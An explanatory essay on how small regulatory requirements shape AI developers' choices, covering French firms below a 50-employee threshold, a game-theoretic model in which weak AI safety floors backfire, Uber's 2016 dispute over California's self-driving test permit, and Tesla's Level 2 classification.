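# How small regulatory requirements shape the technical choices of AI developers

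## Small requirements, technical choices and how firms respond

Many of the duties that governments place on developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are modest. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, get a permit to try out a vehicle on public roads, register a system, or send a regulator a report. A small requirement is a legal duty that forbids no line of research and costs little relative to the developer's budget. Whether a requirement is small depends on the developer, since paperwork that takes a large laboratory little effort can take up much of a start-up's year.

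Legislators usually have ordinary reasons for these duties, such as safer roads, reliable medical devices or national security. A requirement is independently motivated when people can accept it for a reason like these without having a view on which kinds of AI should be built. It can still affect what researchers build, because it makes some designs cheaper to bring to market than others. This interests people who want to steer AI toward safer designs but doubt that a legislature would agree to do so openly. It is also a worry, because a rule with a sensible purpose could accidentally push research in a bad direction.

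Developers make many technical choices when building an AI product. They choose an architecture, meaning the arrangement of a model's parts, and a training method. General-purpose models go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text, and then usually reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers or actions. Developers also choose the data and the scale of the project. Scale is often measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Later, developers choose safeguards (refusal training, filters and access checks) to limit what users can get the model to do, and decide how to release it. Some companies keep a model on their own servers, while others release open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and modify them. Frontier models are among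 the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and some laws define them by training compute.

### How a rule reaches a design decision

Regulatory requirements affect technical choices most plainly through cost. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 young American AI companies. One of them, in health care, said that the demands of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices in the United States, had helped push her company away from AI products that she thought could save lives and toward a more profitable business. A "rule-out" device, which declares a patient's test normal, would have been much harder to get approved than the company's alternatives, because the company would have had to show that the device could exclude every possible abnormality.

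Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can pursue direction A, worth 100 to it, or direction B, worth 97. Without any rule, it picks A. A new testing duty then costs 5 on A and 1 on B, which leaves A at 95 and B at 96, so the company switches to B. If B had been worth only 70, the same duty would have left A ahead by 95 to 69, and the company would have stayed with A. The company switches when the difference between the two compliance costs (here 4) exceeds the difference between the two values (here 3). A rule that cost 20 on both directions would be far more expensive but would not change the ranking. Small requirements therefore have the most influence on choices where developers are already close to indifferent, and outsiders seldom know which choices those are.

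Many rules apply only above a threshold, such as a number of employees or of FLOP. This gives the company a third option, which is to shrink A to just below the threshold. Suppose doing so lowers A's value by 2, to 98. The smaller version is exempt from the duty, so the company does better with it than with either B or the full version of A. When many firms do this, an unusually large number of firms or products end up just under the threshold. Economists call this pattern bunching and interpret it as a sign of avoidance.

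Developers can also come to treat the score on a mandatory evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, as a target. The interviews by Winecoff and Watkins contain two examples, although the pressure there came from investors and customers. One entrepreneur said that outsiders wanted to see at least 90% accuracy, so the company would, if necessary, count an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three. Another had trained on varied data so that the product would work more widely, but it then did worse in comparisons with rivals whose data were uniform. A regulator's test could put the same pressure on developers' choice of data.

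Duties to keep records or publish documents influence developers through the information they expose. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) cites earlier evidence that record-keeping duties, including those in the European Union's data protection law, can dissuade practitioners from building systems that would hold the protected data. A duty to publish can also weaken the document itself, because a company that must publish its safety plan and then follow it has a reason to promise very little.

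Finally, developers treat a rule as a sign of later rules. Some of the start-ups interviewed had adopted privacy protections before any strict privacy law applied to them. But they also believed in privacy, and it is hard to tell a firm that is preparing for a law from one that would have acted anyway.

It is hard to say how often law determines whether a project goes ahead. Chappidi and Singh examined 91 publicly reported cases in which an organisation had dropped an AI system, and found legal concerns in 37 or 38 of them (the paper gives both figures). They also surveyed practitioners about 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that the respondents thought should have been. Legal concerns came up in only one of these 17, where the respondent selected all six categories of reason, while development difficulties came up in 14. The public cases come from a database of incidents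 and controversies, and 85% of those systems were already in use when their owners withdrew them, whereas most of the surveyed projects stopped earlier. Law may well matter more once critics and regulators can see a product. But the survey is tiny, and it could not capture designs that nobody proposed because a rule had made them unattractive.

### When firms comply, avoid or fight

A firm can comply with a requirement, avoid it (by arranging matters so that the rule does not apply), or oppose it (by trying to defeat, weaken or repeal the rule). Winecoff and Watkins use a finer scale by the organisation theorist Oliver, which runs from acquiescence through compromise, avoidance and defiance to manipulation, where a firm tries to take control of the source of the pressure. Oliver predicts that firms will resist more when the law compels a practice than when the practice spreads as a norm,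 and less when they expect to gain from conforming.

The start-ups roughly fitted that prediction. Most of those who discussed privacy law endorsed it. One company was putting off the cost of adapting by selling only in the United States, where the rules were looser than in Europe, but its founder conceded that this could not last. Interviewees were much less positive about the FDA. Five called its process needlessly burdensome or in some respects unscientific, and some companies looked for loopholes or worked in grey areas. Yet one of the five said that customers trusted an FDA stamp more than statistics, so approval had commercial value to weigh against the burden. These are self-reports from a small group, and interviewees may have been less open about using loopholes than about their principles.

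A rough rule of thumb for opposition compares what a firm can save by fighting with what the fight costs. The firm fights when

p(C + F) > L

where C is the cost of the rule to the firm, F is the expected cost of later rules that this one makes likelier, p is the chance that fighting succeeds, and L is the cost of fighting. Take a reporting duty that costs 1 million dollars, a lobbying campaign that costs 2 million, and a one-in-four chance of winning. If the firm expects nothing to follow from the duty, fighting saves it 0.25 million on average and it files the reports. Even a certain victory would not repay the campaign. Now suppose the firm believes that the reports will lead to licensing, with an expected cost of 20 million. The left side becomes 0.25 × 21, or 5.25 million, and the firm fights a rule whose own cost has not changed. Supporters who reply that the rule is cheap are then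 arguing about C with an opponent who cares about F.

F is a belief, so it is hard to observe and firms can easily exaggerate it in public. It can also be negative. A firm that expects a mild rule to satisfy voters and hold off a harsh one has a reason to support the mild rule. This could be one reason why one of California's two frontier AI bills was vetoed and the other accepted. L shrinks when a whole industry shares the cost of lobbying.

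### Developers' reactions and the next rule

The inequality models a firm's choice as a calculation. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, instead considers what people in AI research communities want. Baum distinguishes between extrinsic measures, which impose constraints or incentives on developers from outside, and intrinsic measures, which encourage developers to want beneficial designs. Laws and institutional policies are extrinsic. Intrinsic measures include cultivating social norms, sending messages through people whom developers respect, and stigmatizing harmful designs.

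Baum's main claim about regulation is that people react to the extrinsic measures that bind them, and that their reaction can decide whether the measures work. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed although the authorities rarely enforce them. Conversely, some people believe that a US constitutional amendment against flag burning would lead to more flag burning, as a protest against government repression of speech. Baum drew these analogies from other fields because there was little research on how to promote beneficial AI, and the second is a conjecture about a law that does not exist. The claim is still plausible, and it implies that developers' independent motivation matters even when rules bind them. A developer who accepts that a test is there to keep pedestrians safe has less cause to resent it than one who sees it as a judgement on their research,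 at least while the stated purpose is believable.

Psychologists call the hostile reaction reactance, which the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes as the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone is threatening or taking away. It grows with the importance of the freedom and the extent of the threat, according to *We're all in this together*, a study of responses to COVID-19 rules. People sometimes respond by doing more of what a rule restricts, which is called a "boomerang effect". The theory suggests that a duty to file a form would provoke little reactance, and less than a duty that affects a researcher's choice of problem. But the theory is about individuals, and a company's response also depends on its lawyers and shareholders.

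An economics experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in 2006 comes closer to a minimum legal standard. One player could give up to 120 units to another, who received double the amount. In some rounds the receiver could first impose a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 units. On average, people gave less when the receiver imposed the minimum than when the receiver did not, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. Later replications with other groups of students confirmed that some people react this way, but usually found the loss too small to weaken the incentive much.

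Reactance is relevant to how developers treat a rule they already face. Whether a small rule makes a larger one more likely, the F in the inequality, is a separate question, usually discussed in terms of the foot-in-the-door effect. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, reported two experiments in which people who had agreed to a small request became more likely to agree to a larger one, even when a different person made the second request. Later evidence is weaker. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, some of them in the opposite direction. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions, or about 3% of the variation in people's answers, and found that the topic had to be prosocial. The opposite tactic, starting with a large request and then making a smaller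 one, did almost as well, at 0.15. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that several psychological processes operate at once in these experiments. They include reactance and the wish to be consistent, and there is no reason to expect those two to affect compliance in the same direction.

Experiments on favours between strangers are a poor guide to how legislatures behave. Strict rules have followed weak ones in some fields but not in others, and where they did, a change in public attitudes may have caused both. Companies that fear a slippery slope and campaigners who hope for one therefore have little evidence that weak rules lead to strict ones.

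The same uncertainty affects a debate among people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want far stronger rules, about whether to support weak rules in the meantime. Supporters say that published tests and whistleblower protection can reveal alarming behaviour, and that a government needs to know who can build advanced systems before it can restrain anyone. They also hope that legislators will become familiar with the subject. Opponents object that a weak law may reduce support for a strong one ("we already have rules"), that it uses up campaigners' time, and that it delays some useful technology. There is also a formal result in which a weak safety rule lowers safety. The objection about campaigners' time is weaker when there is no stronger bill to campaign for. The argument about information looks like the strongest one in favour, since better information is useful whether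 or not a second law follows.

### French firms just below fifty employees

The strongest evidence that a modest rule can alter what companies invent comes from French labour law. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, establish a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and take on other duties. These requirements are meant to protect workers, not to influence invention.

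Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched tax records from 1994 to 2007 with patents for 182,347 firms with between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. About three times as many firms had 40 to 45 employees as had 50 to 55. Part of that gap exists because larger firms are rarer everywhere, but firms also cluster just under the 50-employee threshold. The share of firms with at least one patent rises steadily with size, drops just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly.

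Firms near the threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons. The paper therefore compared how firms of different sizes responded to a change they did not control, growth in foreign demand for the goods they already exported. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1% on average after two years. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less than this pattern would predict, and the result held when the analysis allowed each firm its own trend.

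The study's model explains how a light regulatory burden can sharply reduce invention in firms just below a size threshold. It treats the duties as a tax at rate τ on the whole profit of any firm above the threshold, and it assumes that each successful invention adds one product line. Let n̄ be the number of product lines at which a firm reaches 50 employees. If a firm one line short of n̄ invents something, it gains one line's profit but then owes the tax on all n̄ lines, so its reward is multiplied by 1 − τn̄. For a firm already above the threshold, the reward is multiplied by 1 − τ. Aghion and colleagues estimate τ at about 2.6%, and their other values put n̄ at roughly 14. A tax of 2.6% therefore takes about 37% of the reward for the next invention from a firm one line short of the threshold. The rate of invention in the model varies with the square of the reward, so it drops by some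 60% in firms just below the threshold and by about 5% in firms well above it.

They estimate the loss for the French economy as a whole at 5.7% of innovation, or about a tenth of a percentage point of annual growth. This estimate depends on the model far more than the estimated drop in patenting does. It ranges from 2.9% to 9.2% across reasonable values of a single parameter, which governs how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, and the statistical uncertainty in τ gives an even wider range.

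The threshold also changed the kind of invention firms patented. The study counted a patent as radical if it was in the most-cited 10% for its field and year. It found no significant effect on radical patents, and the whole loss was in incremental ones. The proposed explanation is that a firm bound to cross the threshold anyway would want an invention big enough to take it well past. The study also found a shift toward automation, which saves labour. The result for radical patents calls for some caution, because an earlier study by Griffith and Macartney, which compared branches of multinational firms in countries with stricter and looser employment protection, found that strict protection reduced radical innovation and had no effect on incremental innovation.

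The French result shows that a rule with an unrelated purpose can change both the amount and the type of innovation. The result is harder to apply to AI because so few companies build frontier models that no statistical dip could appear among them, and because a developer can adjust its training compute in ways that an employer cannot adjust its headcount.

### Paying for the design instead

If firms' opposition to a rule depends on what it costs them, a government can try to make compliance profitable. In the earlier illustration, a subsidy of 4 for direction B would raise it from 97 to 101, above A's 100, and no company would have to pay for a test. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues for this approach in the United States. In April 2026, Arbel saw little political appetite for mandates and an organised industry that resisted even light ones. Arbel's alternatives are tax credits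 for safety research, rebates for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government procurement, and public awards.

The tax credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded pharmaceutical companies for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but according to Arbel the credit changed how they spent additional funds. Arbel sees the same problem with spending priorities in AI, and recalls that OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team ended up with 1% or 2%. The customer rebate also has the advantage of reaching foreign developers who want to sell in the American market. Incentives for energy-efficient appliances and vehicles led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign their products.

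The main objection, according to Arbel, is that safety research is hard to tell apart from work that simply makes models more capable. Arbel's answer is partly audits and partly that no company would devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. The second point is not very reassuring, because a company can simply relabel work it was already doing. Certification also makes the test score a target again. Subsidies don't remove F from the calculation either. Arbel counts it as an advantage that practices encouraged by subsidy could later become the standard of "reasonable care" by which courts judge negligence, but a company's lawyers can foresee that too. Still, a firm that can decline the money has much less reason to fight than a firm that must obey. Incentives that take money from companies have been less successful. American environmentalists turned to pollution taxes partly to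 win industry over, but industry has largely avoided those too.

### What to ask of a particular rule

Evaluating a claim that a small requirement has steered AI development means answering several questions. What was the rule for, and would people have accepted it for that purpose alone? How much did compliance cost, and did it cost more for some designs than for others? Which technical choice could the rule have affected? Did developers comply with it, avoid it or oppose it?

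The last question, and usually the hardest, is how good the evidence of cause and effect is. A comparison like the French one, between firms on either side of a threshold and before and after a change in their markets, is strong evidence. A product that appears soon after a rule, with specifications exactly at the legal limit, is good evidence about that product but weaker evidence about a whole field. A company's own account of its reasons is useful, but the company may be lobbying when it gives it. The weakest evidence is a design change that merely followed a rule, because AI designs were changing quickly anyway.

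## A model in which a weak safety rule makes AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of AI development in which a safety rule can make the final product less safe, even when companies already do more than the rule demands. They call this backfiring.

A weak safety rule can make AI less safe because several companies contribute to most AI products. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), Laufer gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' notes. The company starts from a model such as GPT or Claude and adds its own clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. If the law makes only this company responsible for safety, the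 developer may leave more of the safety work to it. Laufer compares this to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks.

### How the game works

The game has four steps. First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both. Next, the two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then invests in safety and brings the technology to safety level β0. Finally, the specialist builds on the technology and brings the product to safety level β1, which cannot be lower than β0. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

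In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies invest in. Their payoffs are

U_G = δrβ1 − c0β0²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

where G is the general-purpose developer and D the domain specialist. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue r, and the developer receives a share δ of it. The constants c0 and c1 set the cost of safety work for each company. Because the costs are squared, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

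Suppose that r = 2, c0 = c1 = 1, and δ is fixed at 0.5, so the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the specialist earns 1 for each unit of safety it adds. It raises safety 0.5 above the developer's level, because any further improvement would cost more than it earns. The developer faces the same trade-off, so it chooses β0 = 0.5 and the final product reaches β1 = 1.0. Each company makes a profit of 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

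Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.9, which the product already exceeds. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 whatever safety level it starts from. Even if the developer invests nothing, the specialist earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 by complying, so it does so rather than walk away. The developer's payoff is then 0.9, up from 0.75. It therefore cuts β0 to 0, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

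For floors up to 1.0, a developer that invests nothing earns an amount equal to the floor, so cutting investment to zero is worthwhile only if the floor is above 0.75. Lower floors change nothing. Floors between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce final safety to the level of the floor, and floors above 1.0 increase final safety.

| Floor | Developer's safety (β0) | Final safety (β1) | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
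|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 on specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 on specialist | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 on specialist | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 on specialist | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.0 on specialist | 0.59 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 1.0 on developer, 2.0 on specialist | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At high floors, the developer has to invest something again, because otherwise the specialist would drop out. If the floor is above 4.0, the two companies can't both break even, so nobody makes the product.

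The example also shows that it can be hard to tell in advance whether a requirement is small. A regulator who estimated the cost of the 0.9 floor from current practice would get zero, but once the developer reacts, the specialist's spending on safety rises from 0.25 to 0.81.

### What bargaining changes

The paper also covers the case where the companies negotiate δ after they learn of the rule. In one version, they choose the share that gives them the highest combined payoff. In an example with r = 1, final safety is 0.5 without a rule and the specialist's floor is 0.49. Under the rule, the developer's share rises from 0.5 to 0.8775, while its own safety level hardly falls, from 0.25 to 0.245. Bargaining therefore avoids the wasteful result in which the specialist does all the safety work, but final safety still falls to 0.49 and the specialist's payoff drops to zero.

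A real specialist probably wouldn't sign that contract. Laufer and colleagues therefore also tried bargains that maximise either the product of the two payoffs or the smaller payoff, across a grid of 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares. Some floors backfired under every kind of bargain.

Bargaining can make backfiring less common, though. In the example with r = 2, if the companies choose the share with the highest combined payoff, the range of floors that backfire narrows from 0.75–1.0 to about 0.88–1.0. For floors just below 0.88, the companies do best by agreeing on a smaller share for the developer. The developer then invests less to begin with, so it has less to save by cutting, and final safety stays at 1.0.

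### When a weak rule backfires

With these cost functions, Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some floor on the specialist will backfire. If the floor is just below the level of safety that the market already provides, the developer can cut its investment and final safety will fall only to the floor. The developer then loses almost no revenue but saves a substantial part of its costs. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer has a larger share.

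A safety floor at or above the unregulated level cannot make the product less safe, because the product has to meet it. A floor on the developer alone doesn't reduce safety either, because no one comes before the developer in the chain who could respond by making less effort.

In the fuller version of the game, the companies invest in performance (α) as well as safety (β), and customers pay r_α and r_β for a unit of each. The two kinds of work can interact. A term c_αβ in each company's costs is negative if work on one makes the other cheaper, and positive if they get in each other's way. Some floor on the specialist backfires whenever both companies' costs satisfy

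c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β/r_α, c_ββ r_α/r_β)

where c_αα and c_ββ are the cost constants for performance and safety on their own. The condition ensures that each company would invest in both without a rule. It holds whenever the two kinds of work help each other or do not interact. If they interfere so much that the companies would ignore safety altogether, safety starts at zero and no rule can lower it.

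The paper illustrates this version with one developer and three specialists, who might serve hospitals, law firms and banks. A floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered total safety. In the corresponding figure in a later draft, all three became less safe. A floor on the developer alone made every product slightly safer. Combining a floor of 0.8 on the developer with one of 1.2 on the specialists kept that improvement and made the least safe product even safer.

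*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, the final version of the paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, describes these numbers as illustrations and the theorems as results about what can happen. The numbers are not estimates for real products. One press headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), is too broad even as a description of the model, in which many weak floors have no effect and the harmful ones are those imposed on the specialist.

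### Why companies might welcome a rule

The last row of the table shows a rule that helps everyone in the game. Floors of 1.0 on the developer and 2.0 on the specialist double the safety of the product, and each company's payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.00.

The companies could not reach this outcome through an informal promise. Suppose they agreed to those levels and the developer invested the promised 1.0. The specialist would then earn 1.00 by adding its own promised 1.0, but 1.25 by adding only its usual 0.5. That would leave the developer with 0.50, less than it would earn without the agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it goes back to investing 0.5. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A legal floor solves the problem by acting as a commitment device, which keeps the companies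 from breaking their promises.

Laufer and colleagues prove that such a rule exists in the safety-only game for any fixed split between the extremes. If the regulator raises the developer's safety level by a small amount ε and the final level by 2ε, each company pays for ε of extra safety and shares in the revenue from 2ε. With two attributes, the proof also requires that safety and performance do not help each other too much. If they do, the companies already have a market incentive to improve both and may gain nothing from a rule that requires more.

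In principle, then, companies would pay to have such a rule, so C would be negative in the rule of thumb for opposition. The paper suggests this as one reason real companies call for regulation. Yildirim reports a less generous interpretation from opponents of strict rules, who accuse regulation's supporters of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit.

The model is compatible with both interpretations. In the table, the developer earns 1.00 when the floors apply to both companies, but 1.66 when the same final standard applies only to the specialist. It therefore has reason both to support regulation and to lobby for its own exemption. The specialist would prefer the rule that covers both companies. A large developer's support for regulation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which companies the rule would bind.

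A contract between the companies could also be an alternative to legislation. The game allows only contracts that split revenue in fixed proportions, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts might do better. If a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce a floor, the companies could presumably write the same floor into their contract and sue each other over breaches. The case for a public rule is stronger when the companies can't write or enforce such a contract, or when the product could harm people who are not party to it.

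### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, the specialist always obeys the rule. Suppose instead that the developer in the worked example expects the specialist to meet the 0.9 floor with some probability, and otherwise to add its usual 0.5. If that probability is below 40%, the developer does best to keep investing 0.5, and the rule does no harm. At 60%, the developer cuts its investment to 0.2. Final safety is then 0.9 if the specialist obeys and 0.7 if it does not, for an average of 0.82. Partial enforcement can therefore leave AI less safe than either perfect enforcement or almost none.

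A bigger difficulty is that the game represents safety by a single number, and a unit of safety added by the specialist fully replaces a unit that the developer left out. Laufer's own article says that a specialist cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. A product might then pass a mandatory test despite flaws that the developer would have fixed, and the real loss of safety would be greater than the game predicts. Adapting a model can also damage its existing safeguards. The game excludes this possibility by never letting β1 fall below β0.

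The game also counts only the safety of the finished product. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI companies' experiments led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were still in development or testing, so no specialist could have made up for missing precautions.

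Customers in the game pay for safety, so the companies invest in it without a rule. That is not true of every market. Arbel recalls that Ford offered seat belts for an extra 9 dollars in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from its safety campaign. Where safety really doesn't sell, companies invest little in it voluntarily, so a weak rule can't reduce that investment much. Backfiring is a more serious concern for products such as clinical software, whose buyers have their own reasons to want reliability.

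The game has only one developer, so the specialist has to accept whatever model it gets. In the worked example, a specialist who could buy a model with β0 = 0.5 from a rival developer would earn 0.75 and would refuse the stripped-down one. Competition could therefore prevent backfiring, but it could also create other pressures. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn that models companies racing to develop advanced AI and suggests that rivalry may lead them to neglect safety. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among developers and among specialists to later research.

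The model also leaves out lobbying, because the regulator sets the floors before the game begins and neither company can influence them. If the developer lobbied a legislature that started with balanced floors, the legislature might pass only the floor for specialists. If it then weakened that floor to satisfy the specialists, the floor could fall in the harmful range. Some legislatures put duties on both groups, as the European Union does with developers of general-purpose models and some firms that modify them.

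Finally, the companies cannot move to a country with looser rules. Suppose instead that the specialist could earn 0.5 by using another developer's model in an unregulated foreign market. To keep the specialist at home under the 0.9 floor, the developer would have to raise its safety level from 0 to about 0.27. The specialist would be much better off, but the developer would still gain by cutting its investment in safety, and the product sold at home would still be less safe than with no rule. The developer would go back to investing 0.5 only if the foreign market offered the specialist nearly as much as it had earned before the rule.

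## California's permit for testing self-driving cars

Companies in that model cannot move somewhere with looser rules. But Uber did so in December 2016 rather than apply for a California testing permit that cost about $150.

California passed a law in 2012 that allowed companies to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. The law made the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responsible for keeping the vehicles safe, and the DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014. A company had to hold a permit, keep a test driver in each car, and report crashes and each time the driver took over from the software. By late 2016, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, 20 companies had permits to test a total of 130 vehicles.

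### Uber's week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that steered themselves while two employees watched from the front seats. The same day, the DMV ordered the company to "cease the operations" until it had a permit, as Reuters reported in *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016), and threatened to go to court. Two days later, Uber refused again and kept the cars running.

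Uber pulled its self-driving cars from California roads on 21 December 2016, as the DMV was revoking the registrations of 16 of them. The DMV said it had issued the registrations improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles, according to *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016). Uber had already warned that it might take its cars to places with friendlier regulations, KQED reported, and it now moved them to Arizona. By late February 2017 it was carrying passengers in Tempe. On 2 March, according to Fortune (2017), Uber said that it would apply for the California permit after all, although neither the regulations nor its reading of them had changed. The DMV issued the permit later that month.

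Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving programme, set out the company's legal argument in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber's cars did not yet meet this definition because a person had to monitor them at all times. Levandowski therefore compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of people in the area were driving without a permit. The law expressly excluded driver-assistance systems.

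The permit was for testing with a driver in the seat, which weakens this argument. Almost any prototype at that stage needs monitoring, so on Uber's reading hardly any of the 20 permit holders would have needed a permit either. But the definition refers to what the technology can do, and an unfinished system arguably can't yet do it. The answer depends on whether one classifies a prototype by what it can do now or by what its maker is trying to build. No court decided the question, because Uber stopped testing once it lost the registrations.

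### Why Uber fought such a cheap rule

The permit fee was too small to explain why Uber fought the requirement. C was tiny in the rule of thumb for opposition, so Uber must have expected either that the permit would lead to larger costs or that the fight would be easy.

Consumer Watchdog suggested that Uber did not want the public to see how often its drivers took over. This was a critic's guess, but the reports were public and rivals would have read them. Levandowski denied looking for a loophole and called the dispute an "issue of principle" about when companies can put self-driving cars on the road. A company that accepts the label "autonomous" must also meet whatever the state later requires of autonomous vehicles, so the definition could easily have mattered more to Uber than the permit.

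Uber also had reason to think it would win. Khalifeh (2026) recalls in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that the company had entered New York by registering tens of thousands of vehicles under the city's licences for black cars. When the city considered a cap in 2015, Uber warned customers through its app that they would have to wait 25 minutes for a ride if the measure passed, and the measure never passed. If Uber lost in California, it could go to Arizona, where the governor welcomed it and the state required less.

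The DMV could take the cars off the road within a week without proving that they met the definition of autonomy. After Uber learned this, the $150 fee and some reports were a small burden in return for access to its home city. Uber also kept its operation in Arizona, where one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe in March 2018. The car had a safety driver on board, as California would also have required, so we can't conclude from the crash that California's permit would have prevented it.

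### Where "autonomous" begins

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Californian AV rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives | No |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving | No |
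| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and remains the driver | No |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, under those conditions | Yes |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing | Yes |

Levels 2 and 3 differ in who is responsible for the driving, not necessarily in how well the car drives. Some Tesla owners use the company's Full Self-Driving software for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but it is a Level 2 system, so they remain the driver throughout. A manufacturer largely chooses its system's level by deciding what the person in the driver's seat must do.

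Suppose a company's software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. The company needs an autonomous-vehicle permit, and has to file the associated reports, if it tells drivers they can read a book, but not if it tells them to keep watching. If it improved the software to one mistake every 100,000 miles, it still wouldn't need the permit as long as drivers had to watch. The French firms in the earlier study could stay below their threshold only by staying small, whereas a carmaker can stay below this one indefinitely while improving its product.

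The line has a sensible basis, since ordinary traffic law already covers the licensed driver of a Level 2 car. But people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that rarely fails, so a safety rule that favours this arrangement could make driving less safe. In March 2026, federal investigators moved a probe of Tesla's software to the last stage before a possible recall. EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that the software had failed to detect or warn of impaired cameras in nine crashes, one of them fatal. The crashes show that having a driver responsible for the car doesn't remove the danger, but they don't show whether Level 2 cars are more dangerous than Level 4 ones.

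### Tesla on the lower side of the line

Tesla has told the DMV for years that its system is Level 2. Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2* describes emails in which a company lawyer said the version then in testing would stay at that level. Meanwhile, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was predicting full autonomy within the year. When DMV officials asked a Tesla software director about the prediction in March 2021, they recorded the answer as "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

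The DMV began reconsidering the classification in January 2022, citing recent software updates and videos of dangerous use. If the DMV had classified the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, including those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). The system was still at Level 2 in 2026.

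The classification now also affects what taxi services must report. In July 2025 Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area that it called "Robotaxi", with a human driver in each car. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger transport, treats it as a chauffeur service with the same kind of permit as a limousine company. EVXL quotes a senior commission official, Pat Tsen, as saying in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". Tesla therefore doesn't have to report where its trips go, how many miles its cars drive, or when they get stuck. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, reports all of these.

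Waymo asked the commission to extend its quarterly reporting requirement to Level 2 ride services. In reply, Tesla (2025) quoted the same exclusion for driver assistance that Uber had relied on nine years earlier. Tesla argued that the reports would give the commission a large amount of data of little value and could discourage taxi companies from using technology that prevents crashes, but it accepted driver training and notices to passengers. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, and Waymo would like its rival to face the same requirement.

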